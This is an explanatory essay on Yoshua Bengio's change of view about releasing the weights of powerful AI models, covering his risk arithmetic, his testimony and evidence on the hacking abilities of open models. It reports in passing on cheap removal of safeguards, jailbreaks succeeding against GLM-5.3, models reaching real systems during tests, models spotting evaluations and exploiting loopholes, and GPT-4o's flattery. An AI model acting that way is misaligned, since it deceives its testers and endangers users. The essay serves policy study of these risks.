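# Yoshua Bengio's change of mind on releasing the weights of powerful AI models

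## What Bengio believed about openness, and what changed in 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, which trains large neural networks on data. He joined the Université de Montréal in 1993, founded the research institute Mila, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. By 2022, according to the biography in his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he was the most cited computer scientist in the world by h-index, a common measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. He advocated open science for most of his career, but since 2023 he has argued that developers should not put the most capable AI models online for anyone to download. Many people in the open-source community, including LeCun, disagree with him.

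### Weights, open models and closed ones

He wants developers to withhold a model's weights. A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and their final values are the weights, which researchers also call parameters. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

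An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people, including Bengio, call such models open source. Strictly, that term means the developer has also released everything needed to study, change and share the software, and many open-weight models come without their training data or training code. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through an app or online service. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told US senators at a hearing in July 2023 that a developer who keeps control of a model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. The developer can do none of this after an uncontrolled release (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official hearing record, 2024).

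Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of new examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that refuses dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it for other purposes. Bengio told the senators that training a large model from scratch cost about a hundred million dollars, while tuning one that a company had already made public cost very little.

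### The record before 2023

In practice, Bengio was very open with his work. His Montreal laboratory built Theano, a free software library that let researchers define a neural network mathematically and automatically computed the derivatives needed to train it. With Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville, he wrote *Deep Learning* (2016), a standard textbook, and they put the full text online for anyone to read. He and LeCun founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which from its first meeting in 2013 posted papers and their reviews online and let outsiders join the discussion.

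None of this shows that Bengio had a doctrine about model weights. A textbook and a mathematics library carry few of the dangers he now worries about, and in 2013 nobody had a model that could hold a conversation. His explicit statements about openness are fewer and quite general. In *AI Strategy for Governments*, an undated essay probably from the early 2020s, he credited knowledge sharing with driving research forward and asked governments to encourage "a culture of open science" between universities and industry. He was more careful about data, and wrote of responsible sharing under appropriate licences. He did not discuss the release of trained models.

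*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) supported openness but allowed exceptions. Written after workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants, it says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". But under the heading of prudence, it says that restricting open access to a system's algorithm is prudent when misuse is likely and endangers public health or safety. It also says that the code behind government decisions should be public unless its misuse would be seriously dangerous. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), by other researchers, started from the declaration's principles on openness and prudence and asked what publication norms the field should adopt.

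So the exception that Bengio later insisted on was already in a document with his name on it. Yet in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that in those years it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous, or whether some code should stay out of general circulation. These can both be true, because he was one of eighteen people on the drafting team, the clause dealt with hypothetical algorithms, and the systems in his own laboratory were, as he put it, so incompetent next to humans that it was hard to feel a threat. But anyone who describes 2023 as a renunciation of openness has to account for the clause, since Bengio had already put his name to withholding dangerous algorithms, even though he had not expected to see one soon.

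### From ChatGPT to the June FAQ

Before 2023, Bengio had already encountered the case for catastrophic risk in a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that humanity might lose control of superhuman AI. By his own account, Bengio followed the argument without taking in what it meant for his career. He still thought the field was on a good path, with some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

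OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Bengio first looked for flaws and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was better at what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental in the design and had only used more computing power and longer training, or more and better data. Deliberate reasoning was also what he thought these systems lacked, and he had spent more than two years on a training method that might supply it. If scale was closing part of the gap and work like his might close the rest, his old estimates of when human-level AI would arrive were badly off.

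Bengio took a cautious first public step on 29 March 2023, when, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he co-signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. At that point he worried mostly about people using AI for propaganda and about power becoming concentrated in a few companies or countries. He thought it technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from much of what longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had written about existential risk.

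In March, Bengio's complaint about openness was the opposite of the one he would take to the Senate in July. He feared that commercial competition would make companies abandon their "good habits of transparency and open science". He raised the same concern in a public conversation with Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI* quotes him as saying that industry had had "a good decade" of working more openly, and that he expected much of that openness to disappear.

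By late May, Bengio was describing open models as a danger. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, posted on 22 May, Bengio (2023) sets out his argument in numbered hypotheses and claims. He argues that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. A computer with human-level learning abilities would overtake us because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet. People could therefore build a superhuman system that pursues goals on its own, which could do catastrophic harm if its goals did not include human well-being.

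The simplest route to that outcome is deliberate misuse. Bengio argued that once the recipe is public, one or a few genocidal people are enough. Such people have always existed, but they have rarely had the means. He noted that users had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within months, and predicted that, with cheaper hardware and an active open-source community, any hacker would be able to put their own instructions on top of an open pre-trained model. The uses he described ranged from petty fraud to disinformation to mass murder, though he wrote that AI was fortunately not yet capable enough for mass murder.

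A month later, on 24 June, he published a long dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, said there that he used to think exactly as the sceptic did, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his horizon for superhuman intelligence from 20 to 100 years down to 5 to 20. He attached 95% confidence to the new range. (The figures wander a little between texts. In the later essay on the psychology of researchers he gave the same 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, for human-level AI, and described his old view as "decades to centuries".)

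The FAQ also contains the nearest thing to a formula in his writing on the subject, and access is central to it. He asked readers to put probabilities on four statements:

- A: within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
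- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio remarked in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. Suppose that a million people hold the system and each has an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of misusing it catastrophically. B is then about 1%. With only a thousand holders, B falls to about 0.001%, a thousandfold drop, as he said. But the rule holds only while B is small. If each holder's chance is one in a hundred thousand, B is close to certain with a million holders and about 1% with a thousand, so the same restriction cuts B by a factor of about 100. That is still a large reduction, and it shows why Bengio, who had just shortened his timelines, would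 turn his attention to how many people hold a model. The calculation assumes that the restriction works and that everyone else's defences stay the same.

In the same document, Bengio concluded that society should consider limiting access to large generalist systems that someone could turn into weapons, which would mean that developers would not share the code, the parameters or some of the engineering tricks. He conceded that this would slow research down. The sceptic in the dialogue calls open science and open source values that "both of us hold as dear", and Bengio did not dispute this.

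### The Senate hearing of 25 July 2023

By the time Bengio appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, open weights had become a political issue. In February Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. On 18 July Meta itself released the weights of Llama 2 to the public. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had written to Meta about LLaMA. Blumenthal told the hearing that Meta had released the first version with little thought for risk. He said the second came with more documentation of safety work, but he suspected that business motives were driving Meta's decisions.

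Bengio gave his best-known advice of that day after Blumenthal asked the witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Amodei had recommended watermarks on AI-generated content. Bengio agreed, but said that several models were already public, weights included, and that not everyone who used them would obey a watermarking law. Someone could cheaply tune such a model to act as an internet troll. He said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited fixes anyway, Bengio replied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, that "one immediate fix is to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He added that governments could act on this because very few companies were able to train such models.

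Taken alone, the sentence sounds like a ban on all large open models, and it includes no capability threshold. In his narrower written testimony for the same hearing, Bengio proposed limiting access to source code and trained models only "beyond a critical threshold of competency", and letting licensed people and organisations have them. He also wanted research on AI safety to be open-access. The written testimony is the better guide to his position, because the spoken line was an improvised answer about trolls and deepfakes.

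Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal returned to open source. He granted that it could be an extraordinary resource, then mentioned a group that had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio answered that dangerous code was a tiny minority of all open-source code, but that releasing it made it available to every bad actor, who would need less and less expertise or computing power as the systems improved. He wanted the government to define what counts as a dangerous system, keep revising the definition, and make sure future models were carefully evaluated before release. "I've been a staunch advocate of open source for all my scientific career", he told the senators, and then repeated Hinton's comparison with nuclear bombs. He also thought universities needed ethics boards for AI like the ones they have for biology and medicine,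 because although they seldom have the money to train the largest models, a rich bad actor could scale up their code.

Amodei said that he strongly shared this view, but he conceded that he thought small and medium-sized open models were fine, and that even for the largest ones released so far "the risks are relatively limited". He was not sure he had any objection to open source in that narrow sense. He was alarmed by the direction, because he expected frontier models, the most capable of their day, to pose serious biological risks within two to three years, and open models were growing too. He runs a company that sells access to closed models, so he had a commercial interest in the warning but little in the concession. Bengio had written in May that the catastrophic uses were still out of reach, so the two largely agreed on the facts, but they differed on timing. In the week after Llama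 2 was released, Bengio's spoken advice was to stop releasing large models immediately, while Amodei objected to models that did not yet exist.

### How he has explained the change

The BBC reported in a headline on 31 May 2023 that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio later wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially if, like him, they had built an identity around doing something useful for society. He explained that he meant he was changing his mind about whether his research, a race to close the gap between current AI and human intelligence, was in line with his values.

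The essay in which he made this correction appeared after the hearing and is his fullest account of the change. In it he cited first the shorter timeline and then his reading in AI safety during 2023, from which he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also gave a reason for acting before the evidence was in, drawn from the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that people making decisions have to guard against things they cannot prove, even though scientists should avoid claims they cannot support.

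In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers published by Transformer in October, Bengio (2026) judged himself more harshly than he had in 2023. He admitted to years of "motivated reasoning", saying he had believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made the dissonance too much. The change is mostly one of emphasis, since in 2023 he had already described himself as "somehow looking the other way". The 2026 account is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because he was writing to persuade other people to leave their jobs and may still have been biased. He had acknowledged in 2023 that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

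Bengio's 2026 appeal was about AI risk in general, and motivated reasoning does not explain why he settled on weights in particular. His 2023 essay is more useful on that question. In it, he treated it as a crucial technical point that prompting and fine-tuning could turn an apparently innocuous system into a malicious one, with very little data, at almost no cost, and with less skill than such work used to take.

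## The argument that released weights cannot be controlled

Bengio never set out his whole case against releasing powerful models in one place. He built it up in the June 2023 FAQ, in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he presented to a US Senate forum that December, and in an essay of July 2024, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Put together, it has five premises:

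1. A capable enough model can help cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it.
2. Among very many users, some will be malicious or careless.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply.
4. Nobody can track or recall the copies.
5. Defences may not keep up.

If all five are true, a company that publishes such a model takes a risk on everyone's behalf and cannot undo the release. Hardly anyone disputes that some users are malicious or that files are easy to copy. Critics question how much danger a release adds and whether closed models are much safer, and they argue that open models help defenders.

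### How much limiting access would help

The formula in Bengio's FAQ combines the chance that affordable superhuman AI arrives (A), the chances that someone then uses it to try to cause a catastrophe (B) or makes it dangerously autonomous (C), and the chance that existing defences hold (D). As an illustration, with values that are not Bengio's, let A = 0.5, B = 0.5, C = 0.4 and D = 0.6. The chance that nobody does either B or C is (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. Defences fail with probability 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14, or 14%. Bengio wanted readers to average the result over a range of values, for instance from a poll of experts, so the result from any single set means little on its own.

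Access affects B and C, and Bengio's rule that a 1,000-fold restriction cuts the risk by almost as much holds only while the risk is small. In general, if N people use the system independently and each has the same chance p of causing a disaster, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a 1,000-fold cut in users works out like this:

| Users before and after | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
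|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 10 million to 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 billion to 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | about 1.6-fold |

At the illustrative values above, a 1,000-fold restriction would reduce the total from 14% to about 0.024%, a nearly 600-fold drop. Even if the restriction made every defence useless, so that D fell from 0.6 to zero, the total would rise only to 0.06%. Someone who accepts the formula and still favours openness has to think either that open models make defences almost perfect or that the restriction would fail.

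The calculation assumes that users are independent and equally risky. In practice, the few who kept access would include the developers, who run the most ambitious tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Withholding weights from the public would not prevent such accidents.

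A bigger problem with basing policy on this arithmetic is that a developer who withholds the weights but offers the model to everyone through an app has not cut the number of users 1,000-fold, and may not have cut it at all. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users when Bengio wrote the FAQ. Keeping a model closed can still lower p by making it harder for each user to do harm, but only if the safeguards work.

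### Safeguards on open and closed models

In December 2023, Bengio told the Senate forum that the safeguards on Meta's Llama 2 had been removed with little effort and "only a few hundred dollars". He conceded in July 2024 that fine-tuning such systems still takes technical expertise. But one expert can alter a model and pass it on to people with no expertise. By July 2026, underground marketplaces were selling custom models and jailbroken ones, which no longer refuse dangerous requests, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

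The weakness persists in much stronger models. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in that comparison. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similarly reported, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that safeguards on two other open models barely hindered its tests.

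Closed models can be abused too, as Bengio has said. His December statement mentioned researchers who had got ChatGPT to answer any question, including how to build weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, among them cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. If people can abuse both kinds of model, the case for closed ones depends on what a developer can do once abuse occurs.

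Bengio answered in July 2024 that attackers find weaknesses much more easily in an open model, and that when they find a new one, nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once.

This difference is probably large enough to matter for crimes that people commit repeatedly. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted every operation it described and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, which no developer can do for a model running on a stranger's computer. But Anthropic can only describe the misuse it caught, and banned users can often regain access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said that attackers were using both illegal resellers of access to AI services and cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked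 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The power to withdraw access helps against a single catastrophic attack only if the developer notices while the attacker is still preparing. So the advantage of a closed model depends a great deal on how well its developer monitors its use. A developer that sells access to anybody and checks little has given up much of that advantage.

### Copies, uranium and viruses

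Bengio told the Senate forum that governments know where uranium is, and that they must also know where the most advanced models are and whether anyone is using them dangerously. They cannot know this after an open release, because the copies will be on "countless machines" that nobody has to report. He added that open release would make controls on computing power ineffective. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can try to count. Anyone who downloads the finished weights doesn't need to do that training, and can alter the model without high-end chips.

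AISI agreed in 2026 that an open release is irreversible, but it also counted permanence as a benefit. People who build on an open model know that its developer cannot change or discontinue it, and they can keep their data on their own machines. Any scheme for recalling copies would take that permanence away from honest users too.

Bengio's uranium comparison makes clear that he wants an inventory, but it is less helpful in explaining how to get one, because uranium is scarce and physical, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Closed models have this problem too, since anyone who steals the weights has everything a downloader would have. In July 2024 Bengio wrote that the leading laboratories lacked a strong culture of security and would need very strong digital and physical protection as AI approached human level.

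He borrowed a blunter nuclear comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" This is a fair statement of the stakes if one already believes that AI could kill on that scale, but otherwise it assumes what Bengio has to prove. A bomb also has very few peaceful uses, whereas a model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them. Bengio himself pointed out in the FAQ that nuclear material and equipment are hard to get, while anyone can download software. He took this as a reason to worry more about AI, but it also means that nuclear controls, which work largely by restricting materials, are a better precedent for controlling chips than for controlling files.

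In July 2024, Bengio asked whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He said anyone who found the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of human-level AI. He described the wider question of whether freely shared knowledge is always good for the world as painful for him.

The answer is less obvious than he implied. Scientists published the genome of smallpox in the 1990s, and anyone can still look it up. The disease has not returned, partly because making the virus from its genome would take a laboratory and a good deal of skill, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse an order. In the FAQ, Bengio wanted to guard this later step by making it harder to order such products without registering as a trusted person.

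The smallpox precedent is therefore reassuring only where causing harm is still difficult for someone who has the file. Hacking presents few such difficulties. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. In biology, an attacker with a very good AI adviser would still have to do the laboratory work, so the virus analogy fits computer attacks better than biological ones.

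### What a release adds

The best-known objection to the first premise comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. An open model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if a library book explains the same thing.

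"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed that anyone claiming a risk should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then present evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They should also say how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. The paper reviewed earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most had left out some of these steps. It concluded that the research could not yet show how large or small the marginal risk was.

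Bengio hardly disagreed about the models of that time. He wrote in July 2024 that open release might well do safety more good than harm for now, because academics needed models to study and existing ones were apparently too weak to be catastrophically dangerous. His argument was about models that did not exist yet, which will always be hard to assess with a method that requires evidence of added harm. But he could not treat the future danger as established either.

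Since then, open models have become much better at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 was level with a Claude model from February and well behind the strongest closed models.

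In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in, from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3, which came later, built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). It was still behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August.

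This is one of the clearest cases of marginal risk so far, at least in terms of ability. GLM-5.3 let anyone with the hardware use a model this good at exploits without strong safeguards, which Anthropic had allowed only vetted organisations to do. It also suggests that one company's caution has a temporary effect. Withholding Mythos Preview kept that level of skill out of general circulation for about five months, giving defenders time to prepare, before another company published a model close to it.

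The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does weaken the case a little, but a month is a short time. Developers also have no logs of models run on private machines, so investigators may often be unable to tell which model an attacker used.

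This concerns misuse far more than loss of control, and none of it is evidence of catastrophe. Bengio claimed in December 2023 that public access to a very advanced model would make it easier and cheaper for someone to build an uncontrollable system by accident. That may be true, but the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 did not address it.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Bengio disagreed, for two reasons, with the common reply that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. First, a well-meaning person's AI might still behave badly, since nobody knows how to make an AI reliably do what its owner intends. Second, a majority of good AIs can still lose if attacking is easier than defending. His example was a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once, while the defenders were still looking for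 a cure. He argued that armies have seldom used such weapons because they could also harm the side that used them, a risk that would not deter a rogue AI.

The case for releasing weights is stronger in software, where defenders can use the same model to find flaws first and patch them before anyone exploits them. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that smaller security teams need open defensive tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk. Fasano and colleagues warned against GLM-5.3 but accepted that it could also help defenders.

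Defenders can also benefit from a closed model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not get access from any developer. Releasing a model's weights gives them access, but it also gives criminals access on the same day.

Which group makes better use of them depends partly on habit and organisation. Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI would favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Martin noted at the time that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

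Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks, which were originally written for security testing. Attackers combined these with either cheap open models or resold access. The frameworks worked faster than human attackers and searched exhaustively, but they were also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now.

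Both sides can use this evidence. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Under Kapoor and Bommasani's framework, these findings count against the idea that open models had enabled a new kind of attack. But marginal risk also includes the number of attacks. If an attack that used to take a skilled person days now costs a few dollars, there will be more attacks, and organisations with poor security will suffer most of them.

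The finding is less useful for Bengio's argument because it combines attackers who used open models with those who used resold access, and Martin's account gives no breakdown between them. Some of those who used open models would presumably have bought resold access if necessary, at a higher price and with some risk of losing it. Nobody has estimated how many would have given up instead.

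## Which models he would withhold, and which he would keep open

Bengio's argument applies to very little of the AI that people share online. He told the senators that dangerous code was a tiny minority of open source, and he wrote in the FAQ that access needed limits only for superhuman systems "that are not demonstrably safe". By superhuman he meant able to outperform people at a vast array of tasks. No such system existed in 2023, so on this wording he would not have withheld any model built by then.

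Bengio did not keep to that wording elsewhere in the FAQ, where he was ready to restrict large generalist systems that someone could turn into weapons. In December 2023 he told the Senate forum that an AI able to design a lethal and highly contagious virus would be very dangerous even if it struggled with other tasks. A model could reach this lower threshold well before it was superhuman in general. The threshold also fits his reasoning about misuse better, since a terrorist only needs a model that is good at one thing.

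### Ordinary AI, specialised AI and frontier methods

Bengio regarded the ordinary AI of 2023 as safe, though not always fair or accurate. He worried least about specialised systems. They have no broad picture of how people and society work, so he thought they might make mistakes but were unlikely to escape human control. In his July 2023 testimony, he suggested tracking the size and scope of training datasets to tell specialised systems from general ones.

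This covers loss of control but not misuse. In the same testimony he pointed out that an AI developed with molecular biology data could design either a medicine or a biological weapon. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed this risk by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models. A rule that leaves specialised models open would need a similar provision.

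For frontier models, Bengio would withhold some of the engineering methods as well as the weights. He was most concerned that someone would find an improvement to the algorithm that produces a major jump in intelligence with the data and computing power already in use. If they published the method, any rich organisation could repeat the jump, even if the original weights stayed secret. Withholding methods would disrupt academia more than withholding weights, because universities seldom train frontier models but publish new methods all the time.

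### Open safety research and secret defences

In July 2023 Bengio asked for research on AI safety and governance to be open-access, but he also told the U.S. Senate that only trusted parties should see some of it (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). The summary of his written testimony likewise mentions "shared as well as classified countermeasures". Two months later, his *Journal of Democracy* essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) again supported confidentiality, calling it essential for defensive methods. In comments to a US advisory committee, he again listed open research on safety and governance as one of two kinds of research that needed money.

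Bengio wanted researchers to publish work on how to build and govern safe AI, but to keep secret their work on how to fight hostile AI. If defenders publish their methods, criminals or a rogue AI that has read the internet can design attacks to get round them. He also expected rogue AIs to emerge from the latest published research, so defenders had to be ahead of it. He wanted a network of laboratories to share results privately and pass on safe by-products, for instance in medicine.

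It is hard to say which side of this line a piece of work belongs on. In the September essay, Bengio included safety methods among the things the laboratories would share with one another, whereas in July he had wanted research on safe AI methods to be open to everyone. A technique that makes a defensive AI reliably obey its operators would be useful to every developer of powerful AI. If the laboratories kept it secret, other developers would go on building less safe systems. Fewer people would also look for mistakes in it, which is why cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Bengio's case for confidentiality is convincing for details such as what a monitoring system looks for, but much less so for general alignment methods.

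### How a capability threshold would work

Bengio's December 2023 statement and the independent audits he had asked for in July together make up most of a procedure for deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

A regulator would start with the computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Bengio pointed to Biden's order as an example. Its general reporting line was 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training compute is

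6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads in training. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion weights and read 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the line.

Models above the threshold would go through tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would then have to show, with scientific evidence, that the system was safe enough. Bengio compared this to drug approval, where the authorities treat a new drug as unsafe until its maker proves otherwise. After that, he wanted a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether to allow open release.

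The compute filter can flag large models that turn out to be harmless and miss small ones that are dangerous. Later testing can correct only the first mistake, because testers never see the models the filter misses. Bengio expected regulators to adjust the threshold as AI became more efficient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, has since found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The amount of compute used in that training has therefore become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

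Passing a hard hacking test shows that a model can hack, but a model may fail only because it was given the wrong prompt or tools. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Testers of an open model also have to consider how other people might extend its abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Bengio, warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a little fine-tuning or extra reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. They also describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

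If the tests miss something, the developer of a closed model can still react. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

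This leaves very little room for Bengio's exception for demonstrably safe systems. He had told the senators that no advanced system of the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control, and in December he added that safe AI "can easily be made unsafe". An open model would have to stay safe whatever a stranger did to it, and no developer knows how to show that. Above the threshold, his burden of proof therefore amounts to a ban on open release until the science improves. Such a ban is easier to accept if the threshold is the ability to help kill millions of people than if it is the ability to find flaws in software, because defenders want that ability too.

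### What he has since said in favour of open weights

By 2025 Bengio was discussing the benefits of open weights in more detail than he had at the Senate. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), which the research organisation FAR.AI published and dates to 22 April 2025, he said that the question was not black and white. He said open weights speed up development, including work on safety, and that his own group was using the leading open models. He also said they have a good political effect because they share out power "in a way".

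He still feared what people who want humanity to disappear could do with very powerful frontier models, "which currently are not yet out". He may have meant that nobody had built such models, or only that nobody had released them. Either way, almost two years after the hearing he still thought the dangerous release lay in the future. His remark about his own group also counts against his spoken advice in 2023 to stop releasing large models, because if every developer had followed it, his researchers would probably have had much weaker models to study.

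Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, but according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent his views. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it is better evidence of what a broad group of experts could agree on than of his own position. The experts found that open weights let people with little money adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, but also let attackers study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users but not a determined one who has a copy.

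They also pointed out that judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how small increases accumulate. For example, if each of ten releases raised some risk by 10% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as it started (1.1^10). A developer who compares a new model only with existing open models will not notice this increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

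### Making open models harder to misuse

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems whose solution would make open releases safer. They sort the problems into five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing models under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards. The group of 22 co-authors includes Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, so it has people from different sides of the argument.

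The most encouraging results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. An attacker then has to teach the model that material from scratch, which is harder than uncovering what it has already learned. Bengio and colleagues reported that filtering could be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later. In one project it took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

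Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but to work badly for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Even in biology the results are mixed, since OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is where open models have most clearly become more dangerous.

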